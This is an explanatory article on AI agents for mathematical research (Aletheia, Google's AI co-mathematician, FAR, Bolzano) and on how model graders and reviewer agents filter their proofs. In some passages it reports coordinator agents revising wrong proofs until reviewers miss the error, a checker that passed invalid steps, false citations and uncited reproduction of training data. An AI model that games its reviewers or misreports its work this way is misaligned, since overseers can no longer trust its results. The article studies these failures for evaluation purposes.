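Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia uses a model grader to select which of its answers to open problems mathematicians should read. In December 2025 the company ran Aletheia on 700 problems from the Erdős Problems database, and a team of mathematicians reviewed every answer that passed the grader. Of the answers they could classify, about a third were correct, one in 15 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and one in 50 still appears to be new.

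### Generating, verifying and revising

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents Aletheia as an agent that writes, checks and revises whole solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. Aletheia runs on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and also attempted the First Proof problems. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the agent as a loop with three components.

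1. A *generator* writes a candidate solution.
2. A *verifier* reads the candidate and looks for flaws.
3. If the verifier finds the candidate correct, it becomes the final answer. If it needs only minor fixes, a *reviser* updates it.
4. Otherwise the agent can try again or admit that it has failed.

Aletheia therefore accepts a solution when a model grader approves it without seeing a reference solution. The agent can also give up, which matters because a language model can write something that looks like a solution to almost any problem. Google DeepMind says this option made the agent more efficient for researchers to use.

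Any errors left in a final answer are ones the verifier missed, as with any proof revised to satisfy a grader. Gemini Deep Think powers both the generator and the verifier, so they are more likely to miss the same errors.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had too few experts to evaluate answers to all 700 problems, so they used the verifier to narrow the set to 212. Mathematicians, most working outside their own fields, read these quickly and kept 27 for closer study. Specialists checked the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

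The team could classify 200 of the 212 answers. The other 12 were ambiguous, in some cases because the problem was open-ended.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier's precision is 31.5% (63 of 200) if an answer only has to be technically correct, and 6.5% if it also has to address the intended problem. These figures exclude ambiguous answers. Counting those first as all wrong and then as all right gives ranges of 30–35% and 6–12%.

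A better proof checker would have helped less than these figures suggest. If the verifier had also rejected all 137 flawed answers, the share of accepted answers that solved the intended problem would have risen only to 13 out of 63, or 21%. Rejecting only the 50 answers that misread the problem would have raised it to 13 out of 150, or 9%. The verifier would need to catch both kinds of error before mathematicians could expect most accepted answers to be useful.

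The counts also set a minimum for how often the loop accepted bad proofs. Aletheia's final answer was technically correct for 63 problems and flawed for at least 137 of the other 637. So it accepted a bad proof on more than a fifth of the problems where it had no correct one. The true rate is higher if some of the ambiguous answers were flawed, or if the verifier rejected some correct ones. Nobody knows how many correct answers the verifier rejected, because the team did not have time to read the rejected answers.

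The verifier was still useful as a filter. If the other 488 answers contained nothing of value, a mathematician had to read about 16 answers, instead of 54, for each one that was correct as intended.

The human verdicts are somewhat uncertain too. Only 27 answers reached the specialists, so at least 36 of the 63 technically correct ones must have been dropped at the quick first reading. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have accepted noisier judgements at that stage to work faster. A reader outside the field could have dismissed a good answer as flawed or as a misreading of the problem.

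### Problem 75 as listed and as intended

Erdős problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, shows how a careful proof can answer the wrong question. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined vertices different colours, and an *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edges between them. As the database stated it at the time, the problem was whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinite size larger than that of the set of whole numbers, in which every finite part has a large independent set. Specifically, for every ε > 0 and all large enough *n*, any *n* vertices must include an independent set of more than *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> vertices.

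Aletheia answered yes, and its argument is short.

1. The mathematician Chris Lambie-Hanson proved in 2020 that, for any function *f*, there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every part needing *k* ≥ 3 colours has at least *f*(*k* − 3) vertices.
2. Let *f*(*x*) = 2<sup>2<sup>*x*</sup></sup>. A part with *n* vertices then needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours, for *n* of any reasonable size.
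3. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set, and the most common colour covers at least *n*/(log₂ log₂ *n* + 3) vertices.
4. The double logarithm grows more slowly than any power of *n*, so this number eventually exceeds *n*<sup>1−ε</sup>.

For example, if *n* = 2<sup>32</sup> (about four billion), eight colours are enough. Some colour therefore covers at least 2<sup>29</sup> vertices, which is more than *n*<sup>0.9</sup> = 2<sup>28.8</sup>.

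Every step of Aletheia's argument is valid, but Erdős had also wanted the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices, and the argument doesn't limit their number. The database reproduces the question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition, although he included it in a 1982 paper and in another from 1995. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only when they consulted outside experts.

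A second solution shows that the condition matters. Another internal model at DeepMind tackled a stronger version of the listed question, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the *n* vertices. It used a *shift graph*, whose vertices are the pairs (*x*, *y*) with *x* < *y* from an ordered set *D*. An edge joins (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*) whenever both are vertices.

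Any *n* vertices of this graph include an independent set of at least *n*/4. Suppose we toss a coin for each element of *D* to put it in group A or group B, then keep only the pairs whose first element is in A and whose second is in B. We can't keep two joined pairs, because their shared element would have to be in both groups. We keep each pair with probability ¼, so the average number kept is *n*/4, and some outcome of the tosses keeps at least *n*/4 pairs.

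The chromatic number depends on how large *D* is. If *D* has only ℵ₁ elements, as the intended question would require, we can label each element with its own infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, because there are at least ℵ₁ such sequences. We can then colour each pair (*x*, *y*) by the first place where the two labels differ, together with the digit of *x*'s label in that place. If (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *z*) had the same colour, the labels of *x* and *y* would have the same digit in a place where they differ, which is impossible. This colouring uses only as many colours as there are whole numbers, so the chromatic number is too small.

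The model therefore took a much larger *D*, with 2<sup>ℵ₁</sup> elements. The mathematicians repaired one invalid step by assuming the continuum hypothesis. Under that assumption, the graph has chromatic number exactly ℵ₁. But it has more than ℵ₁ vertices, so it answers the stronger question only as the question is listed.

A verifier that receives only the listed wording should accept both Aletheia's proof and the repaired version of the second proof. More careful reading, a majority vote over many readings or a Lean proof of the same wording would not change this, because the evidence of the mistake in the wording was in other papers. The database entry cited all three of Erdős's papers, so a reviewer agent could in principle have compared them, but it would have needed instructions to question the problem as well as the proof.

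Most of the 50 misread answers arose because Aletheia did not have the database's conventions for technical terms, so it often used a different but legitimate meaning. For example, "convolution" can mean either of two ways to combine functions *f* and *g*. The additive kind sums *f*(*a*)*g*(*b*) over pairs with *a* + *b* = *n*, while the Dirichlet kind uses pairs with *ab* = *n*. If both functions always equal 1, the additive convolution over positive whole numbers is *n* − 1, whereas the Dirichlet convolution is the number of divisors of *n*, which is 2 for every prime. A theorem about one can be trivial or false for the other. Supplying the conventions with each problem would have taken little effort and might have prevented many of these errors, though it would not have helped with problem 75.

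The unintended readings often made the problems trivial, so they are overrepresented among the successes, like the misstated Lean problems. Of the technically correct answers, 79% addressed an unintended reading.

### Nine new solutions, then five, then four

Feng and colleagues say the longest and most arduous part of the work was the final stage, when they searched the literature for earlier solutions and compared each answer with the intended problem. They had once counted nine new solutions. When they posted the study on 29 January 2026, they counted five, along with eight problems that earlier work had already solved. A week later they moved one of the five to the already-solved group, leaving four new solutions and nine problems solved earlier. Liu and the March 2026 revision of Feng and colleagues' general paper on Aletheia also give the number of new solutions as four.

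| Revised classification | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Apparently new solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| Apparently new solution to part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but an earlier one exists | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia located a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The problem they moved was 935, which is about the *powerful part* of a number, meaning the product of the prime powers in its factorization whose exponent is at least 2. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72. One of the problem's three questions asks whether the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), or of a longer product of this kind, can exceed any fixed multiple of *n*². Aletheia showed that it can. Its solution takes whole numbers *x* and *y* with *x*² − 8*y*² = 1 and sets *n* = 8*y*², so *n* and *n* + 1 = *x*² are both entirely powerful. It then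 finds cases in which *n* + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. For example, *x* = 99 and *y* = 35 give *n* = 9,800 and *n* + 2 = 2 × 13² × 29, so the powerful part of the product is more than 169 times *n*².

After the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to the database's discussions, pointed out that problem 367 contains almost the same question. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, 12 days before the Aletheia run began. Feng and colleagues found from the logs that Aletheia had not opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. They accepted that Aletheia had found the solution independently, but it was no longer new. The specialists had missed the earlier solution because it was under a different problem number in the same database.

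Feng and colleagues deliberately finished their checks before announcing anything, and between their first evaluations and the study's publication, other people independently obtained results on five of the 13 problems, including 652. On problem 333, the checks allowed the team to correct a social media claim that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an open problem. Aletheia had already traced the answer to a 1977 paper that Erdős co-wrote.

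### "Subconscious plagiarism"

The logs of problem 935 could rule out copying because the earlier solution was so recent. For older work, a log can show that an agent did not open a paper during the run, but not whether the underlying model learned the paper's contents in training. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it, and neither its users nor its logs reveal the source.

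They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. The problem is to find how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances, and in particular how that number grows with *d*. Bannai and Bannai had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened that paper during its reasoning, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel, whose title and authors are very similar.

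Problem 397 is harder to interpret. It asks whether only finitely many products of distinct central binomial coefficients, the middle numbers in the even rows of Pascal's triangle, equal another such product. Aletheia gave an infinite family of solutions. Writing *C*(*m*) for the middle number in row 2*m*, the smallest member of the family is

$$C(3)\,C(4)\,C(50) = C(2)\,C(6)\,C(49).$$

This is easy to check, because *C*(50)/*C*(49) = 3.96, and 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 both equal 5,544. The same question had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and someone on a web forum had complained that it was too easy. The model may have seen the forum thread in training, or it may have solved an easy problem in the natural way.

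A correct proof with no citation is therefore weak evidence of originality, and searching the logs strengthens that evidence only a little. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They also think it highly plausible that people had already found all of the apparently new solutions, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but had not thought them worth publishing.

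### Obscurity rather than difficulty

The study concludes that these 13 problems were listed as open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. The nine with earlier solutions support this conclusion. Similarly, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025) reports an earlier search in which GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved. At the time, the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

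Of the four that still appear new, problem 652 follows immediately from a known theorem about how often points can lie on curves. Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half of the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs across the other line. Every point is equally far from both members of each pair on the other line, so it has fewer than ¾*n* different distances, and the answer to the question as listed is no. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction, and Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the problem as partly solved.

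Problems 75 and 654 show how much the figure of 13 depends on judgement. Both answers are correct for the listed wording but fail when Erdős's extra condition applies. He seems to have posed problem 654 both with and without that condition, but he left it out of problem 75 by mistake.

Feng and colleagues think most highly of the solution to problem 1051. Suppose *a*₁ < *a*₂ < … are whole numbers that eventually grow at least as fast as *c*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> for some *c* > 1. The problem is whether the sum of the fractions 1/(*a*<sub>*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must be by assuming that the sum was a fraction with denominator *q* and deriving a contradiction.

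1. Let *P*<sub>*n*</sub> be the product of the first *n* numbers. Multiplying the sum from its *n*th term onwards by *qP*<sub>*n*</sub> gives a positive whole number, so this tail of the sum is at least 1/(*qP*<sub>*n*</sub>).
2. A rational sum also forces the numbers to grow regularly, with *a*<sub>*n*</sub> roughly *L*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> for some fixed *L* > 1.
3. *P*<sub>*n*</sub> is then roughly *L*<sup>2·2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, but the tail is roughly *L*<sup>−3·2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, which is eventually smaller than 1/(*qP*<sub>*n*</sub>).

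The study describes the problem as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest, and the argument does not obviously follow an earlier human one. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise it into a research paper. But the experts thought none of the original five solutions would have justified a paper on its own, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

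The conclusion about obscurity applies to the problems that Aletheia solved. A system of limited ability will tend to solve the easiest problems, so the conclusion may not hold for the other 687. AI systems have since resolved harder problems by Erdős. Liu reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians consider that result worthy of a top journal.

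### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

The 13 problems are 1.9% of the 700, but that figure overstates how often Aletheia proves open conjectures. For five of the 13, it located a published answer, which is useful but different from finding a proof. It produced its own solution to at least part of each of the other eight (1.1% of the 700). Four of those solutions (0.6%) still appear to be new, and only two of the four (0.3%) settle the whole problem.

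The denominator is also poorly defined, because some of the 700 problems already had published solutions and some had faulty wording that made them easy or changed their meaning. Aletheia might have done much better or worse on another list. The verifier may also have rejected correct proofs for an unknown number of the 488 problems without an accepted answer. The study measures how useful a filtered batch of answers was to one team, not a proof writer's success rate.

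It also matters how strictly the team applied the word "correct". The published solutions are versions that people rewrote, and the remarks beside them reveal that Aletheia's original output for each of the four new results contained a mistake:

- For problem 652, it cited a theorem that the team could not find and used the wrong exponents. A similar theorem with different exponents made the argument work.
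- For problem 1051, it claimed strict inequalities in a lemma where they did not hold.
- For problem 654, it added a wrong answer to the version with no three points on a line.
- For problem 1040, its answer to the second of two questions was an incorrect appeal to a partial result in the literature.

Experts could repair or remove these mistakes without changing the main argument, so it is reasonable to credit Aletheia with the results. But a rule requiring error-free output would have rejected all four. The false citation also shows that an agent with web access can still misquote the literature, although Google DeepMind says that web access prevents spurious citations.

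Feng and colleagues do not say how many hours the experts spent, but the experts read 212 answers and studied 27 of them closely. That is 53 readings and about seven close studies for each result that still appears new. As an invented example, suppose a first reading took one hour and a close study, including the literature search, took 20. The total would be 752 hours, or 58 for each of the 13 answers and 188 for each of the four new ones. Close study would take nearly three-quarters of that time, so a verifier that saved only the first readings would leave most of the work to the experts.

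The team published the full breakdown, including the failures, on Terence Tao's advice. They observe that claims about AI accelerating mathematics usually describe cases where a system found something faster than a person would have, and leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier publications. For the four new results here, that work might well have taken longer than a suitable specialist would have needed to solve the problems, since Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could have solved any of them easily. However, nobody knew in advance which four of the 700 problems to give to which expert.

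## Google's AI co-mathematician: reports that need every reviewer agent's approval

Aletheia returns an answer once its verifier approves it. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is stricter, because several reviewer agents read a whole research report and all of them must approve it. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench where a mathematician and a group of AI agents can work on an open-ended problem for hours or days. In May 2026, only a small number of mathematicians had access. The system runs on commercially available Gemini models and does not use Lean, so all its proofs are in ordinary prose.

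### From a question to a final report

A project begins with a conversation in which a coordinator agent proposes a research question and goals. The other agents start work only after the user approves the question and goals. In one example, the user asked for upper bounds on variants of the moving sofa problem. The coordinator asked which variant the user meant, and whether the aim was to prove a known lower bound optimal or to find any upper bound. Such questions might have prevented many of Aletheia's misreadings, but they could have prevented the one in problem 75 only if the user knew about the missing condition.

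The coordinator then opens *workstreams*, each with its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Each workstream must produce a report with margin notes that give the origin of its claims.

1. The workstream coordinator submits it to several reviewer agents.
2. The reviewers examine content and style. They can check references, the output of code and the logic of the argument.
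3. If any reviewer objects, the coordinator revises the report and resubmits it to the same reviewers, who persist from round to round.
4. The report is final when every reviewer has approved it.
5. If the coordinator cannot get approval, it can escalate the dispute. The system then marks the workstream as unfinished and warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems.

Similarly, a coding agent cannot declare a program finished until the program passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the expected answers in the tests. Reviewing the expected answers matters because a wrong program can pass a test whose expected answer is wrong.

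When every reviewer must approve a report, a flaw gets through only if all of them miss it, but a single reviewer can block a correct report. Extra reviewers add less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Approval also doesn't show that the research is valuable. Zheng and colleagues say that automated reviewers are good at catching errors in local logic, algebraic slips and missing citations, but lack the intuition to judge a paper's depth or significance.

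### How revision can hide an error

Zheng and colleagues report two ways in which the review process fails. In the first, the coordinator cannot repair a flawed argument and keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the error, even though the argument is still wrong. Zheng and colleagues call this "relatively rare" but give no rate. To measure it, experts would have to count these errors in a set of approved reports, because the system's own reviewers miss them.

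This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a proof depends on a sequence of numbers approaching a limit, but the sequence may not have one.

1. The first draft claims that the sequence has a limit because it is bounded. A reviewer objects that 0, 1, 0, 1, … is bounded and has no limit.
2. The second draft cites a theorem about bounded sequences. A reviewer looks it up and objects that it guarantees a limit only for a subsequence, meaning some selection of the terms.
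3. The third draft switches to a subsequence that has a limit, which is a standard and valid step. Two pages later, it draws a conclusion about every term of the original sequence, which does not follow.
4. The reviewers confirm that the coordinator has dealt with their objection, and they approve the report.

If the coordinator can't find a correct argument, the reviewers can approve a version only by missing its error. As with repeated attempts at a problem, approval is less trustworthy the more rounds it takes. Suppose the coordinator can find a correct argument for 50 of 100 reports. In every round, each of those 50 has a 50% chance of producing a correct version that the reviewers approve, and each of the others has a 10% chance of producing a wrong version that they approve.

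| Round of approval | Correct reports approved | Wrong reports approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 74% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 61% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 8% |

After ten rounds, the reviewers have approved almost all of the 50 reports that could be made correct, along with about 33 wrong ones. The example assumes a constant 10% chance of approving a wrong report in each round, but in practice that chance could rise as the coordinator adapts to the reviewers' objections. A user would benefit from knowing how many rounds a report took.

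### Twenty fresh checks of an accepted proof

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, studied the same failure on competition problems, mostly with Gemini models from 2025. They examined a system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that alternates between checking and fixing a proof, and accepts it after it passes five checks in a row. Luong and colleagues had tried this system on 30 hard problems, with up to 100 parallel runs for each. The system accepted a solution to 28 of them, but experts put its accuracy at 24%.

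Dang and colleagues ran the system once with its default settings, and it accepted 15 solutions. A model grader with reference solutions gave 14 of them full marks and the other zero. The two tests used different graders and probably different numbers of attempts, so we can't tell from them how much harm the extra attempts did. But they show that this kind of false acceptance can be common in some set-ups, even if it is rare in the co-mathematician.

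The one bad solution claimed two partial results and admitted that the final step was missing, yet it had passed five checks in a row. Dang and colleagues then ran 20 fresh checks with the same grader, and only six accepted the solution. When they deleted the admission, none accepted it. They conclude that the admission led the grader to check the partial results instead of the original problem.

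A checker that accepts a proof 30% of the time will accept it five times in a row about once in 400 tries. A system that makes many attempts can therefore pass all five checks by chance, and fresh checks of the accepted proof will often reveal this.

### Review that never ends

In the second failure, the reviewers and the coordinator never agree. Zheng and colleagues describe cycles of revision and rejection, known informally as a "death spiral", in which the reasoning becomes increasingly hallucinated. They have added measures against this, but models still often disagree with one another. Early users learned to recognise the pattern and trust the output less.

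The coordinator may be unable to repair a real error, or a reviewer may keep raising a mistaken objection. A mistaken objection can do more damage, because the coordinator may have to replace something correct to satisfy it. In either case, the latest draft of an unfinished report may be worse than an earlier one. The system keeps a version history, so a user can return to an earlier draft.

More lenient reviewers would end disputes sooner but approve more wrong reports. Dang and colleagues prefer strictness because a false acceptance ends the search, while a false rejection only causes another round. They tested this on the 1,000 expert-marked solutions in IMO-GradingBench, counting a mark of 6 or 7 out of 7 as acceptance.

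| Grader | Flawed solutions accepted | Good solutions rejected | Same category as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17% | 26% | 28% |
| Strict grader that also sees three other attempts | 27% | 9% | 50% |
| DeepMind's grader with a reference solution | 32% | 6% | 59% |

The strict grader agreed with experts least often, but it worked better inside their system than the version that saw other attempts. A benchmark that ranks graders by agreement with experts would therefore have ranked the less effective one higher. However, a strict grader is useful only if the system can do more than reword the proof in response to its objections.

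Dang and colleagues therefore have a model write the disputed claim as a statement separate from the proof, and fresh copies of the model try to prove both the claim and its negation. A proof of either is evidence about the claim, though that evidence still depends on a model grader. The system scored 55% on the 30 hard problems with this step and 34% without it, even when the version without it had a generous allowance of computing for every problem. A model grader marked both versions.

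Dang and colleagues also argue that a flawed proof misleads a model when it judges a claim taken from that proof, but their evidence for this is weaker. The system settled 30 of 73 claims in isolation, and 25 when it was also given earlier attempts at the full problem. They stress that it failed to settle 20 of the first 30 once it had the attempts. But it must also have settled 15 of the other 43 only when it had them, so much of the difference could be chance. They also did not compare the attempts with irrelevant text of the same length.

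### Kourovka problem 21.10

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the co-mathematician on Problem 21.10 from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The problem is whether every finite group has a *just finite* presentation.

A presentation describes a group by generators and the relations they satisfy. For example, one generator *a* with the relation *a*² = 1 gives a group of two elements, 1 and *a*. A finite presentation of a finite group is called "just finite" if removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The presentation above is just finite, because without its relation the powers of *a* are all different. The relations *a*⁴ = 1 and *a*⁶ = 1 together describe the same group, since they imply *a*² = 1. But removing either one leaves a finite group, with four or six elements, so this presentation is not just finite. Finding a presentation that is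 not just finite does not answer the question, because the same group may have another that is.

The system opened one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. Zheng and colleagues describe the workstream that led to the proof.

1. A coding agent searched for presentations that were not just finite and found two. The coordinator developed a general method for producing more.
2. The coordinator recognised that this did not disprove the claim, and submitted a report with a sharper conjecture.
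3. During the review, one reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the original claim. The coordinator adopted it and wrote a proof.
4. A reviewer agent found a flaw in the proof, and the system marked it as incorrect.
5. Lackenby read the rejected draft and saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's objection, he realised that he knew how to fill the gap.
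6. He explained the correction, and the system wrote a complete and correct proof.

Lackenby then generalised the result, added examples and requested a final review in a new workstream, which found two minor problems.

The reviewer was right to reject the draft. If it had answered only "incorrect", however, Lackenby would not have had the strategy or known where the gap was. A reviewer limited to yes or no at the earlier stage also could not have suggested the method. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection do not measure either contribution. If the unread answers that Aletheia's verifier rejected contained similar ideas, nobody noticed them.

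This is one case that the developers chose to publish, and it needed a specialist. Lackenby said that the system works best when the user knows the area. Reading every rejected draft would also take a lot of time, although an attached objection at least gives the reader a place to start.

The other two published cases involved less repair. The system produced proofs of two conjectures for Gergely Bérczi, whose work with AlphaEvolve appears above. People were still checking those proofs when the paper came out. The system also proved a lemma for Semon Rezchikov, and the proof withstood careful checking. Zheng and colleagues report that some users found the system less effective. Three selected cases are too few to estimate the precision of approved reports.

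### Twenty-three of 48 on FrontierMath Tier 4

Zheng and colleagues also report that the co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, compared with 19% for its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are research-level problems with final answers that Epoch AI can mark, unlike its open problems. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and the developers did not see them.

That was a record in May 2026, but newer models have scored higher. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite September scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Claude Fable 5.1. Those scores are for a revised version of Tier 4, so they are not directly comparable with the May score.

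Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain over the base model to the combination of parallel workstreams, enforced review and better tools, so it does not measure the effect of review alone. The co-mathematician could also work for up to 48 hours with no limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), whereas Epoch usually tests models in its own set-up, with a Python interpreter and a token limit. The developers could measure the contribution of review by running the same system with and without reviewers, using the same amount of computing for both.

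The benchmark also marks only the final answer, and the system had to give one when time ran out, even if its reviewers still objected. The score therefore doesn't measure how often approved reports are correct. A combinatorics problem from an internal test provides some evidence that review helped. The reviewers found several errors like those the other models had made, and the co-mathematician went on to solve the problem.

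### A fresh agent for every review

Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, rely on reviewers with no memory of the work. They gave groups of commercially available coding agents a research area, papers and software, and told them to keep making progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

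A fresh agent had to review each result, and sometimes the reviewer used a model from a different company. An early prompt, however, let the agents decide whether to use separate reviewers, while a later one required independent review and the correction of existing results.

For papers, five fresh reviewers read each stage of the draft. A coordinating agent decides which objections are valid, has another agent fix those problems, and repeats the review if it considers any of them major. No reviewer has a veto, so one mistaken objection cannot block a paper. But the coordinating agent can dismiss a correct objection, which the co-mathematician's rule of unanimous approval does not allow.

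A persistent reviewer that has found an error can insist on a repair, whereas each fresh reviewer might miss it. But a fresh reviewer has not seen the earlier objections, so it is less likely to concentrate on the passages that changed. A developer could use persistent reviewers during revision and fresh ones for the final decision. If the author then revised the report to satisfy the fresh reviewers too, their approval would also become less informative.

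The agents claimed to have certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems, meaning that a separate program had checked the justification for each bound. In a later audit, agents found that this program had accepted invalid steps in some justifications, because it did not enforce some of the necessary conditions and made tiny errors in calculations that should have been exact. The agents repaired the program and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the original bounds passed the new check, and a fresh set of runs certified 203. None of the bounds turned out to be false.

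### Auditing a random sample

Gusev and Bernal Neira had read only part of the output when they released it. They found no major scientific error in that part, but they don't say how large it was or whether they chose it at random, so the error rate in the rest can't be estimated from it. Lean had accepted proofs of some results, but they had not yet compared the formal statements with the claims in the drafts. They estimate that a full review would take about 160 working days, at three days for each of the 53 papers and programmes.

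They propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. This would measure precision directly. For instance, if experts checked 20 of the 45 potential papers at random and found nothing seriously wrong, they could be 95% confident that at most four of the 45 had serious errors. At three days per paper, this would take 60 working days, compared with 135 to check them all. The saving would be much greater for a larger collection, because the sample needed for a given level of confidence grows slowly and then levels off.

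Such an audit would not cover rejected work, so experts would also have to sample rejected drafts to estimate how many correct proofs or useful ideas the reviewers discard. The audit also depends on the experts noticing errors, and Zheng and colleagues warn that flawed arguments produced by repeated revision can be hard for people to untangle. An auditor could allow more time for reports that needed many rounds of revision and publish a separate error rate for them.

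## FAR and Bolzano: selecting results from thousands of open problems

FAR and Bolzano are AI systems that collect thousands of open problems from research papers, attempt them, and select the answers that a mathematician should read. Aletheia, by contrast, worked through an existing list of 700 problems. FAR and Bolzano have to judge whether each proof is correct, whether the problem is really open, and whether anyone would care about the answer. Experts have confirmed only a small part of the output, mostly results that the developers chose, so these confirmations are weak evidence about the rest.

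### From 51,110 papers to 77 results

Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA fouille des milliers d’articles*, describes FAR as a system that can start from a field of study instead of a particular problem. Its developers tried it on combinatorics because they knew the field well enough to check the results. The science news site Techno-Science reports how many papers, problems or answers were left after each stage.

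| Stage | Left afterwards |
|---|---|
| Collect papers | 51,110 papers |
| Keep papers in the chosen field | 5,245 papers |
| Extract conjectures and possible open problems | 6,453 problems |
| Check whether each problem is still open | 4,717 problems |
| Attempt every problem and keep answers presented as new | 1,050 answers |
| Have other AI agents check those answers | 598 answers |
| Keep the answers that seem interesting enough | 77 answers |

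The check on whether problems were still open removed 27% of them before FAR tried to solve them. This saves money, although such a search can miss existing solutions. Answers presented as new then went through three checks, which Techno-Science describes as independent.

The last filter discarded 521 answers, more than the 452 that the checking agents rejected. FAR's definition of "interesting" therefore matters at least as much as its standard of proof, but Techno-Science doesn't give that definition.

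Filtering for interesting results can also make the remaining answers less reliable. Suppose 538 of the 598 accepted answers (90%) were correct and 60 were wrong. If the filter kept 11% of the correct answers but 30% of the wrong ones, because a false claim can be more striking than a true one, 59 correct answers and 18 wrong ones would remain, and precision would fall from 90% to 77%.

### What 15 hand-picked results can show

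FAR's developers examined 15 results they considered particularly interesting. All 15 were mathematically correct, but the automated searches had missed that someone had obtained one of them a few months earlier.

If the developers had drawn the 15 at random from the 77, this would be good evidence about the other 62. Suppose *w* of the 77 answers were wrong. The chance that a random sample of 15 would contain none of them is

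$$\binom{77-w}{15} \Big/ \binom{77}{15}.$$

This is 5.9% for *w* = 12 and 4.5% for *w* = 13, so the developers could be 95% confident that at most 12 of the 77 were wrong. The evidence on novelty would be weaker because, by the same kind of calculation, as many as 19 of the 77 could be rediscoveries.

But the sample was not random, so neither limit applies. We know only that at least 15 of the 77 answers (19%) are correct, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. Perhaps the developers preferred results with proofs they could follow easily, which would make the sample better than average. Or they may have preferred bold claims, which are more likely to be false, and then a perfect score on 15 answers would be more impressive than one in a random sample.

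When they chose the 15 also matters. The outcome is a real test of FAR if they picked them from the statements alone and then read the proofs, but a perfect score was guaranteed if they read more than 15 proofs and set aside the bad ones.

The sample provides even less information about the 598 answers that the checking agents accepted, because 521 of them failed the filter for interest and may differ from the other 77 in ways that affect correctness. Many of the 521 could be easy consequences of known theorems, with short proofs that are usually right. To find out, the developers would need random samples of these 521 answers and of the 452 that the agents rejected.

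Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI successes but not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". FAR avoids this problem by including the number of problems it attempted, 4,717, but most of the answers its agents accepted are unverified. Its success rate is 0.3% if only the 14 results that the developers found to be both correct and new are counted, and 13% if every accepted answer is.

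### Bolzano's rounds of proving and verifying

Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail how their open-source system, Bolzano, works and how they counted its successes. Most of the team is at Charles University in Prague. Bolzano works on each problem in rounds.

1. One or more *provers* receive the problem and three shared documents: research notes, candidate proofs and an account of the current outcome. Each tries to prove the claim, refute it or settle a special case.
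2. A *verifier* reads the attempts, identifies unjustified steps and decides what to add to the documents.
3. A *summariser* writes a short record of the round.
4. The next round starts from the updated documents, until the system has used its fixed number of rounds.

All of these agents are language models without web search or the ability to run code, so during the proof search they can't look up a cited theorem or test a formula numerically. Several provers can work in parallel, but the large experiments used only one per problem, set to its maximum reasoning effort.

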